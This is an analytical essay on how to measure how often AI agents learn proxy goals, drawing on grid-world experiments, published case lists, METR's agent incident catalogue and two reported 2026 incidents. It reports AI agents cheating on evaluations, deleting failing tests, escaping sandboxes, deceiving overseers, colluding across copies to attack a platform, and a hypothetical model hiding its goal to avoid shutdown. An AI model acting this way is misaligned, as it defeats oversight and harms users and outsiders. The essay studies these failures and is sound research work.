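Regret-based training keeps a store of levels where the agent's regret is high and has the agent practise on them. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels accumulate in the store even if they are rare in the original mix. A second theorem shows that an idealised version of this method rules out the problem: any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

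Practical versions fell short of this guarantee but usually beat standard training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them were robust at an α of 1%, where standard training failed. The most advanced version also edited stored levels to make similar ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested. When the same editing method had to estimate the best return from past play, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests, because agents there rarely reached a score high enough to give a good estimate. So whether agents learn the proxy goal or the intended goal in a given environment can depend on the training procedure.

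### The same dependence in earlier experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this result as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is a stronger claim than "greatly improved". The share of levels that taught the agent anything was probably below 2%, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's way, as Armstrong and colleagues found. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller positive shares, so the minimum needed in CoinRun is unknown.

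Agents in their maze needed far more variety. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16 over successive experiments. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

The maze result shows a difficulty with α, which is that its value depends on the proxy as well as the environment. Suppose the region measures five cells by five and the cheese is equally likely to be in any of them. The cheese is then away from the corner in 24 levels out of 25, so α is roughly 96% for the proxy "go to the corner". For the proxy "go to the top-right area, then look for cheese", α is about zero on the same levels, because going to that area is always right in training. Researchers can therefore calculate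 α only for proxies that somebody has thought of.

In Monster Gridworld, the apple-and-shield game from Shah and colleagues, the length of training episodes varies instead of the levels. Collecting an apple adds one point and colliding with a monster subtracts one. A shield adds no points, but it destroys the next monster that runs into the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes.

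During the first 25 steps there are almost always monsters, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. In the longer test, trained agents often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though they still ate some apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen what happens when the monsters are gone, and they behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

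The short episodes did contain some relevant evidence, since the agents ate some apples, earned points for them, and never earned a point for picking up a shield. But preferring shields was good enough in training, much as in the theorem. It is also unclear whether to count this experiment as one environment that sometimes produces a proxy goal or as three environments, one of which does.

### What a share of environments measures

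In all of these experiments, the researchers chose how often training would separate the goals. That is the right way to study a cause, but it makes the share of environments with a proxy goal hard to interpret. Under standard training, all three grid worlds produced a proxy goal at an α of 0.1%, and two did at 1%. At about 10%, hardly any misgeneralization was left. That share is therefore 100%, 67% or about zero, depending on the α the researchers chose.

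How objects are encoded and how long training lasts also matter. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the grid as a stack of yes-or-no maps. In the main experiments, one map marked the cheese and six identical maps marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that they repeated the dish map to elicit a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. When they used a single map for each object, even standard training was somewhat robust at small values of α, and adding maps made it much more likely to fail. The length of training had a smaller effect. With an α of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when standard training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not solve the problem.

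The reported α is approximate. The researchers set it by choosing how often to use a level generator that mostly makes distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of that generator's levels, and the agent can't learn from these levels which goal is right. A nominal 10% is therefore closer to 9%. This error is small compared with the others, but outside a grid world nobody would have a generator whose errors they could check.

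The environments were also not a random sample of tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the corner maze to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger for a task that might induce goal misgeneralization, and Keys and Chests to a proposal by Matthew Barnett from the same year. Langosco and colleagues built both environments by altering games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games for studying generalization. In the original Procgen maze, the cheese is placed at random, so going to the corner is not a reliable way to find it. A census would therefore record a corner-seeking goal if it included the altered game, but probably not if it included the original instead.

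Shah and colleagues explicitly required each example to show a model that behaved well in training and badly in deployment, visibly kept its capabilities, and pursued some identifiable goal in deployment. All five of their main examples show a proxy goal because they were selected to meet these criteria, so they don't establish a rate of five out of five.

Calculating a proper share would require a sampling frame, which exists for seeds but not for tasks. Nobody has a list of the tasks people train agents on, or a settled rule for when two tasks are different. A benchmark could serve as a small substitute. Researchers could draw games at random from Procgen, train agents on the unaltered versions, and then apply changes fixed in advance. This would give a valid rate for Procgen under those changes, though the rate would still depend on how people designed the games and the changes. Applying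 it to other tasks, such as operating forklifts, would need a separate argument.

Counting runs is still no better a guide to agents in general. The calculation at the start of this section holds, and a thousand runs in one maze are still a sample of one maze. But the calculation assumes that environments are drawn at random from a population, and no existing collection is drawn that way. Adding more environments that researchers designed to produce failures would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

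### Rates with conditions attached

One response is to give up on a general rate. On this view, the only meaningful figure is a conditional rate, which is the share of runs with a proxy goal given a procedure, an environment and a probe:

$$r(A,E,T)=\Pr_{s}\left[\pi_s \text{ pursues a proxy goal on probe } T \mid A,E\right].$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $E$ is the environment with its mix of levels, $T$ is the probe and $s$ is the random seed. One conditional rate is the fraction of standard training runs in Cheese in the Corner, at an α of 1%, in which the agent heads for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Conditional rates remove some apparent conflicts. A share of 2% helped greatly in CoinRun and was too little in Cheese in the Corner, but these results are compatible because they concern different environments.

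As in the yellow-line maze, the rate depends on the probe. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating simple sums, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request from the user. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, the model generally asked for the values it needed. But when given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was. The goal of asking at least one question before answering shows up only on a probe where no question is needed.

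Philosophers call this general difficulty the reference class problem. One thing belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. A single agent may be a grid-world agent, an agent whose training had an α of 1%, and an agent that saw six maps of the dish, with a different rate of proxy goals in each class. Critics usually raise the problem against definitions of probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the main rival accounts. Part of his answer is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that no unconditional probability underlies the conditional ones. He concedes that a practical problem remains, because anyone who has to act must still choose which conditional probability to use.

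This concession allows an objection to the conditional view. A developer about to train an agent for a new job has to decide whether to pay for extra probes or safeguards. The job is not Cheese in the Corner, and to decide, the developer needs one number for this system rather than a list of conditional rates.

Probability theory does supply one. If the possible conditions are $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, then

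$$\Pr(\text{proxy goal})=\sum_i \Pr(\text{proxy goal}\mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i).$$

The first factor in each term is a conditional rate, and the second is the developer's probability that the new system meets that condition. Suppose experiments had found proxy goals in 80% of runs when α is below 1%, in 40% when it is between 1% and 10%, and in 5% when it is higher. A developer who gives these conditions probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% would estimate a 30.5% chance of a proxy goal. Another developer, who accepts the same experimental results but suspects that the new task's training data are less varied, might give them 70%, 20% and 10% and estimate 64.5%.

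The disagreement may not matter. Any weighted average of these rates lies between 5% and 80%, so a safeguard that pays for itself at 3% is worth buying whatever the developer believes about α. A safeguard that costs \$2 million and would prevent a \$20 million loss from a proxy goal is worth buying whenever the probability is above 10%, so both developers should buy it. If it cost \$10 million, the threshold would be 50% and the two would decide differently. They could then examine a sample of the training situations to see how often a suspected proxy diverges from the intended goal. That would settle much of the argument about α, though only for proxies they had thought of.

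The reply is much stronger when the new system falls under none of the measured conditions. The experiments that varied α used small networks in grid worlds and arcade games. A developer who relied on them for a language-model agent would have to guess the conditional rates as well as the weights, and the limits of 5% and 80% would no longer hold. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a new kind of agent, that class may be very broad or may not exist. A general rate over a properly sampled set of tasks would then be valuable, if only as a starting point.

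A developer who needs a starting probability and takes it from the share of published environments is in effect assuming that new tasks resemble the ones researchers built to separate two goals. The developer would do better to write down the conditional rates, the guesses that fill the gaps, and the weight on each condition. A colleague who thinks the new task resembles CoinRun more than Cheese in the Corner can then change the weights without changing the measured rates.

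## Counting published cases

One way to get a rate without running experiments is to count published cases. The population is then the papers and catalogues that describe how particular agents behaved.

There is a good argument for counting published cases. They span games, language models and real use, whereas a list of random seeds covers one training procedure and a suite of games covers only games. Shah and colleagues alone discuss two grid worlds, a 3D simulation, two language models and several image classifiers. Researchers have also examined each case individually. For example, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a passable end wall to find out which of two proxy goals one agent had. Someone running a fixed probe on a thousand agents could not give each one that much attention.

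Real incidents also avoid a weakness of experiments. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems, can demonstrate behaviour that may not occur in real-world settings. The same worry applies, probably more strongly, to experiments with a simulated mouse whose view of the grid contains six identical maps of a dish.

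A good write-up describes an intended goal, a proxy goal and a situation in which the two lead to different behavior. Other researchers can use that description to test their own agents. But a rate estimated from published cases is reliable only if those cases resemble the agents that haven't been written up, and that depends on how cases get published.

### Five examples and how they got in

Shah and colleagues state their criteria for including a model, which makes their list easier to assess than most. Each model had to behave well in training and badly in deployment while keeping its capabilities. It also had to score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task, so that an observer could attribute a goal to it.

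"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" presents five main examples, including "Cultural transmission", an agent that follows a partner from sphere to sphere, and InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences.

| Example | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Capabilities | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monster attacks | Collect apples and shields | Collecting both, dodging monsters | Hand-designed |
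| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Chopping at a given speed | Hand-designed |
| Evaluating expressions | Work out the answer with as few questions as possible | Ask questions, then work out the answer | Asking the user, arithmetic | Hand-designed |
| Cultural transmission | Go to the rewarding points | Imitate the demonstration | Getting around, imitating another agent | In the wild |
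| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when that is harmful | Answering questions, grammar | In the wild, possible case only |

The rule about bad behaviour excludes every agent with the intended goal, the rule about capabilities excludes capability failures, and the rule about a near-optimal score excludes agents with muddled goals. The maze agent that reached the cheese in about 71% of its mazes might well have failed the near-optimal score rule. The list may therefore make proxy goals look clearer than they are in the population.

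Three of the five examples are hand-designed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples built to show goal misgeneralization provide little information about how likely it is.

The two examples "in the wild" should be more informative, since nobody set up the training to go wrong. Another team had built the sphere-visiting agent to study how agents learn from one another. In training, its expert partner dropped out at random during the episode, and the agent received no reward for following itself. In the test, the agent had new partners, which stayed throughout the episode. With a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own reward. So even in this case, the proxy goal became visible only because someone had paired the agent with a bad partner. Shah and colleagues learned of the case from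 Ed Hughes, who had worked on the agent, rather than by searching a list of agents.

InstructGPT may not be a case of goal misgeneralization. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so giving informative answers did as well in training as pursuing the intended goal. But the people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If they preferred answers like this one, the feedback was wrong, and the example is not goal misgeneralization. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the ratings of such answers were quite noisy. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, so only one firm case remains that nobody designed.

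The paper has five, ten or eleven cases, depending on which appendices are included. One appendix adds CoinRun and four image classifiers from earlier work, including one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. The classifiers only label pictures, so they are not agents in the sense used here. Another appendix describes a toy assistant that infers from a user's past bookings that she likes expensive night flights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents for a single paper, so counting papers would give theirs the same weight as a paper about one agent.

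### Failed attempts and a different failure

A list of successes also leaves out failed attempts. Langosco and colleagues describe four experiments with altered arcade games in which the agent acts capably but pursues the wrong objective. This result is much less impressive if they tried forty ideas and dropped the rest than if they tried only four. Researchers seldom report how many ideas they tried, and the usual format of a paper gives them no reason to.

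Langosco and colleagues offer a reason to expect many more cases than anyone has reported. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. They think these are weak assumptions, since almost every real-world problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But they add that the conditions are "by no means sufficient", because whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the model and the learning method. Many tasks therefore seem to leave room for a proxy goal, but how often agents learn one remains an empirical question.

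Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, is known for a list of specification gaming examples, which has the same limitation. Every entry is an example of the failure, so the list shows that specification gaming occurs and what forms it takes, but not how often. Specification gaming also differs from pursuing a proxy goal, because the agent exploits a flawed reward, as the programming models did when they wrote their own lenient tests. Adding Krakovna's examples to a count of proxy goals would combine two kinds of failure and still leave both without a denominator.

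### What selection does to a rate

The effect of selective publication is easy to calculate. Suppose every agent has either the intended goal or a proxy goal. Let $b$ be the true share with a proxy goal, $q_P$ the probability that an agent with a proxy goal ends up in the record, and $q_I$ the same probability for an agent with the intended goal. The share of recorded cases that show a proxy goal is

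$$s=\frac{b\,q_P}{b\,q_P+(1-b)\,q_I}.$$

Suppose that of 10,000 agents, 500 (5%) have proxy goals and 9,500 have intended goals. If researchers publish half of the proxy cases and 1% of the intended ones, the published cases include 250 proxy cases and 95 intended ones, so the proxy share is about 72%. If they instead publish 10% of the intended cases, the published cases include 950 intended ones, and the proxy share drops to about 21%. A reader who took the published share for the base rate would overestimate the base rate about fourteenfold in the first example and fourfold in the second.

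In terms of odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{q_P}{q_I}\times\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Only the ratio of the two publication probabilities matters, and anyone who knew it could calculate the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to that ratio. If 72% of the record consists of proxy cases, the base rate is about 34% when the ratio is 5, about 5% when it is 50, and about 0.5% when it is 500. Collecting more cases under the same rules would give a more precise value of $s$ but would not narrow this range.

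For Shah and colleagues' list, $q_I$ is zero. The recorded share is then 100% for any base rate above zero, so the base rate cannot be calculated from it.

Publishing dull results along with striking ones would solve only part of the problem, because nobody can say which goal an agent has until someone probes it. Suppose researchers are five times as likely to probe an agent that has a proxy goal, because they look where they expect trouble, and ten times as likely to write up a probe that reveals a proxy goal as one that does not. An agent with a proxy goal is then 50 times as likely to appear in a published paper as one without. Publishing every completed probe would reduce that ratio to 5, but if 5% of all agents had proxy goals, about 21% of the published cases would still show one.

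Widening the record to every paper that trains an agent would not help either. Such papers commonly report only how well their agents perform in ordinary situations, so for most of the agents it would remain unknown whether they learned the intended goal or a proxy.

Selection can also hide proxy goals. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so in training it behaves exactly as a model with the intended goal would. Researchers would find it hard to catch, and if they published anything about it, they would probably record it as a success. For goals like this, $q_P$ could be lower than $q_I$. The same published record can therefore overstate how common conspicuous proxy goals are and understate how common well-hidden ones are.

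### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, which tests frontier models, compiled its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly from real use. As of June 2026, it listed 44 incidents in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Each has scores for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five of the incidents involve elements of both.

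METR began the collection for a pilot assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations of models that companies had shared with it, 24 came from public documents that METR had a language-model agent search, and two came from companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use, so perhaps half of the catalogue comes from real use.

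The catalogue's inclusion rules differ by source. In its own evaluations, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept the 18 that seemed "most interesting" in a quick and ad hoc review. From public documents, it included every individual incident described in enough detail. If METR had kept all the cheating solutions from its evaluations, they would make up about four-fifths of the catalogue instead of two-fifths, even though no agent had behaved differently.

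Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google or Meta. These counts depend on how much each company discloses, so readers can't infer from them that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Treating the counts as rates would penalise companies that describe individual incidents in detail.

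METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. No agent in the 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could catch all 44. This is reassuring about the known incidents, but an agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, so the finding is only weak evidence about unknown ones.

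The catalogue also excludes evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. This rule is sensible for a record of what agents do unprompted, and it fits the concern that Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise about artificial tests. Most of Shah and colleagues' examples, however, came from nearly the opposite approach, and a similar rule would have excluded all three of their hand-designed cases. Merging the two lists would therefore combine deliberately created cases with cases that were included partly because nobody had set out to elicit them.

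### Overreach, deception and proxy goals

Even a complete version of METR's catalogue would not be a count of proxy goals, because overreach and deception are different from having a proxy goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair some software, and the agent breaks out of its sandbox, the restricted area in which it is supposed to work, to do it. The agent has overreached, but it may be pursuing exactly the goal it was given, by means the user had ruled out. The CoinRun agent does have a proxy goal, but it would not qualify for the catalogue because it breaks no rules and conceals nothing.

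METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that only makes the task look complete is a better candidate for having a proxy goal than one that completes it by forbidden means, since the latter may well have the intended goal.

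Some of the disagreement is about how to state the intended goal. If the designers wanted the agent to finish the task within its limits, then finishing it by any available means is a different goal that could be a proxy for the intended one. Whether the incident is goal misgeneralization would then depend on training. If the agent never had reason to cross a limit in training, the two goals would have earned the same reward, much as in CoinRun. If training rewarded solutions that crossed limits, the reward was flawed, and the incident is closer to specification gaming. The InstructGPT example raises the same question, but Shah and colleagues could at least ask someone who had worked on the model. METR notes that the public material about an incident often contains very little information, which makes the incident difficult even to grade.

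The word "routinely" is a claim about frequency, and 44 selected incidents could not support it alone. METR also had evidence from the incentives that companies' training processes produced, the companies' own adversarial tests, and the full set of cheating solutions from its evaluations. The cheating solutions are the most promising source for a rate, because an evaluator can count every solution it checked, honest or not. Dividing the cheating solutions by that total would give the rate of detected cheating per checked solution on METR's tasks. That rate would have the denominator that the catalogue lacks, but it would not measure how common proxy goals are.

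A catalogue's growth rate can't replace that denominator either. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) surveys 109 records added between February and April 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Atherton notes that some of the records describe earlier events.

Researchers could supply the missing figures with little extra work. Those who describe three environments with proxy goals could also report how many environments they tried, how many agents they probed in each, and how they chose which to describe. If they found proxy goals in three of the 20 environments they tried, readers would learn that 15% of that group's attempts produced one. This rate would depend on the group's ideas about where proxy goals might arise, but readers could compare it with the rate from another group that kept the same records.

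## Counting deployed systems

People who buy, use or regulate AI agents deal with products such as ChatGPT Agent or Claude Code. Counting those products avoids the need to argue that they resemble agents trained in mazes or described in published cases. If someone tested every agent in service and found that 8% pursued a proxy goal, the figure would describe the agents people rely on.

The population is also finite. Every agent in service on a given day already exists, so a full census would have no sampling error, whereas a rate over random seeds covers agents that a developer might have trained but never will. Many organisations have a stake in the result. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. However, a census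 requires a list of the agents, which is difficult to compile.

### Thirty agents, or 95, or 600

The AI Agent Index is a public catalogue of prominent agents. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30. AIAgentsList.com, a directory they used as a cross-check, lists over 600. If six products pursued a proxy goal and appeared on all three lists, they would make up 20% of the Index, about 6% of the candidates and about 1% of the directory.

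The 2024 edition covered 67 agents. The later edition covered fewer than half as many because the researchers had changed the criteria to document fewer systems in greater depth. Treating the two editions as a census would wrongly suggest that the population had shrunk, at a time when new products were appearing faster than before.

A system now has to meet criteria on agency, impact and practicality. For agency, it must be able to do most of a task independently, pursue a high-level objective through at least three tool calls of its own, make changes on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. It can meet the impact criteria with any one of several qualifications, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that is worth at least \$1 billion or has signed certain safety commitments. For practicality, it must be a publicly available, general-purpose product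 that people can use without software engineering.

These rules suit a guide to influential products, but they leave out many agents that a census of proxy goals might need to include. The public-availability rule excludes agents that AI companies use internally, which METR's pilot assessment examined and which Staufer and colleagues describe as much more opaque. The general-purpose rule excludes legal assistants and tools that only write code. The Index includes Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code, but it excludes GitHub Copilot. The general-purpose rule would also exclude clinical systems like those in Santoro's hospital example and every maze and platform-game agent, since none of them can adapt to a new kind of task.

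The 95 candidates are not a sampling frame either, because a random draw from them would include only agents that were already well known. Staufer and colleagues found the candidates by asking the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for significant agents, then consulted two experts on Chinese products and compared the result with other lists.

A single entry may stand for thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and permissions, because 13 of the 30 entries are enterprise platforms, which typically let a business assemble its own agents. For these, the researchers described the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. Where a company sold both ready-made agents and a tool for building them, the researchers merged the two if they served comparable uses and kept them separate if they had different audiences. The AI Agent Index website lists five OpenAI products,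 and a different merging rule could have produced fewer.

### Products, models, versions, copies and sessions

Claude Code is one product, but it can run any of Anthropic's Claude models. The default depends on the subscription, and the user can choose another. "Claude" names a family of models, and each session runs on one or more specific versions, each with its own fixed parameters. A version is in effect a checkpoint that the developer decided to ship, and many copies of it can run at once. A session is one stretch of work, in which a copy works on a task until it finishes or something stops it. It can involve several copies if an agent hands parts of the work to others.

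Choosing among these units amounts to choosing weights. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the model in product $i$ pursues a proxy goal and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight that product gets. The rate is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If every $w_i$ is 1, $R$ is the share of products that use a model with a proxy goal. If $k_i$ is the number of products that use the same model as product $i$, setting $w_i = 1/k_i$ makes $R$ the share of models with a proxy goal. Setting $w_i$ to the number of sessions on product $i$ makes $R$ the share of sessions handled by a model with a proxy goal.

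Suppose ten products use three models. Model A is in six of them, model B in three and model C in one, and only A has a proxy goal. The rate is 60% of products and 33% of models. If C's product is so popular that A's six products handle only 5% of all sessions, the rate by sessions is 5%. A regulator deciding how many products to inspect would need the 60% figure, while someone estimating how many users are exposed would need the 5%. Far fewer than 5% of sessions might show anything wrong, since most of A's sessions may never reach a situation where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

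Deployed products probably far outnumber the models they run on. Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all 30 agents rely on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, limits this finding to agents from outside China, which fits better with the paper's remark that Chinese developers run their own models. Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, so if each of those five uses its own family, the 30 products rest on about eight families.

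Two versions within a model family may have learned different goals, but 30 products may still hold far fewer than 30 separately learned goals, which limits how much independent evidence they provide. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on a few models, which makes a census easier. But in the University of Cambridge release, Staufer warns that a safety regression in one model could spread to hundreds of agents.

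The formula assumes that each product has one model, which is often false. Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose among models from different providers. On such a platform, $x_i$ can change from 0 to 1 when a customer switches models.

### What scaffolding and fine-tuning can change

It also assumes that a model's goal is the same in every product. Products differ in their scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Scaffolding doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't undo whatever goal training produced, but it can determine whether that goal ever shows in the model's behavior.

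A model might learn in training to make a program's tests pass when its designers wanted it to make the program work. In one product, the model can edit the program but not the tests. If the tests are thorough, it can pass them only by fixing the program, so the proxy goal does no harm. In another product, the same model can also edit the tests, and can therefore delete the ones that fail. This extra permission creates a distinguishing situation that never arises in the first product. A probe in the first product would reveal nothing about the model's behavior in the second, even though the parameters are identical.

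Permissions can also vary within one product. Claude Code has a planning mode that is close to an ordinary chatbot and a mode that approves its actions automatically, so it can take many steps without asking. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, works by itself once a user gives it a task. Staufer argues in the Cambridge release that behaviours critical to safety come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. This is a good reason to test whole products and, when counting goals, perhaps to treat the model version as the unit and the scaffolding as part of the probe.

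A harder problem arises when the maker of a product and the developer of the model intend different things. Suppose a shop instructs its agent to recommend the shop's own brands, and the agent does so even when another brand would suit the customer better. The agent is doing what the shop intended, but the developer may have intended it to give honest advice. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on the HubSpot business platform as the joint product of HubSpot and its customer, neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed. Researchers conducting a census would have to choose whose intention to measure against, and that choice could change whether they count an agent's goal as intended or proxy, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

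Fine-tuning alters a model's parameters, so a company that fine-tunes a model for its product has produced another trained agent. The effect on behaviour may be small. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on four differently filtered versions of a chat dataset and had another model rate how concerning each result's behaviour was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, and the four variants averaged between 2.91 and 3.04. But the researchers fine-tuned only once per dataset, and the average came from 1,500 conversations that were not independent. Fraser and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmless fine-tuning made models substantially more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. These results give no sound basis for assuming that a fine-tuned variant has the same goal as its parent or a different one.

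### Two events in July 2026

Two incidents show how much a rate can depend on the unit counted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 copies that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

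Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models. A "run" is a session in which an existing model attempts a task, not a training run.

| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
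|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 700 copies that joined the attack | About 1,200 copies that used the message board | 58% |
| METR | The same 700 copies | All copies launched, in the tens of thousands | 3.5% if there were 20,000 |
| AISI | 10 sessions with unsanctioned actions | 122 sessions | 8% |
| AISI | 9 such sessions with Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 sessions with Mythos 5 | 21% |
| AISI | 1 such session with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% |
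| AISI | 2 models with at least one such session | 7 models | 29% |

METR estimates that about 95% of the copies involved were of one internal research model and about 5% were of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 700 copies were not 700 different agents in the sense that matters for learned goals. Counted by model, the event adds two to the total, or slightly more, because METR can't rule out a small contribution from other models. The 58% figure also depends on when participation is measured. METR found that over 90% of the agents on the board were taking part once the attack was under way, up from about 20% shortly before.

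AISI's 8% is an average over an uneven mix of models. At each model's observed rate, about 26 of the 122 sessions would have included unsanctioned actions if all had used Mythos 5, and three or four if all had used GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by 122 would give a worse measure, because AISI states that they were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI also says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

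Probably neither event belongs in a census of deployed systems. OpenAI did not intend the internal research model for production. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but in both evaluations it ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and AISI notes that the models it tested were not commercially available in those configurations. A census that followed the Index's rule on public availability would include the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol products but exclude both incidents. A regulator worried about what agents can do to outsiders might well prefer a rule that includes the incidents.

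Neither report classifies the agents' goals. METR investigated seven questions, on topics such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they collaborated and whether they concealed their actions. None was about whether an agent had learned a proxy goal. METR did conclude that many of the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. This may be goal misgeneralization, since a score is a natural proxy for solving the task, but that depends on how OpenAI trained the research model, and OpenAI withheld some of those details. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning, which would help to settle such cases.

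AISI's explanation fits overreach at least as well as it fits a proxy goal. According to AISI, the agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task. Nobody had specifically told it to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in some sessions an error in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI is unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

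### What developers disclose about testing

Classifying the agents in a census requires probing them, and there is little public evidence of any safety testing. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy as of the end of 2025. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the index's 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23.

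These figures measure disclosure, so they show how little outsiders can check, but a company may test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no experiments on the agents. They wrote "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" only when they confirmed that something did not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts. By publication, only 23% had responded at all, and companies had commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents.

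Some entries are blank because Staufer and colleagues did not normally count evaluations of the underlying model alone, even if the model had been through many tests. This rule is reasonable, given how much scaffolding can change a model's behavior, but it is hard to apply consistently. They report documented third-party testing for three agents, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Another 23 have blank entries, which leaves four agents in neither group. Claude Code must be one of the four, because it is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Its entry on third-party testing cites a benchmark of attacks on tool use from Anthropic's system card for the model Opus 4.5.

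A safety evaluation also need not be a probe. Claude Code's entry for internal evaluations refers to a section on agentic misuse, meaning people using an agent to do harm. HubSpot's agents went through penetration testing, in which hired experts look for ways to break into the software. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for false statements, fairness, and whether users could trick it into breaking its rules, among other things. An agent could do badly on any of these tests with exactly the intended goal, or pass them all with a proxy goal.

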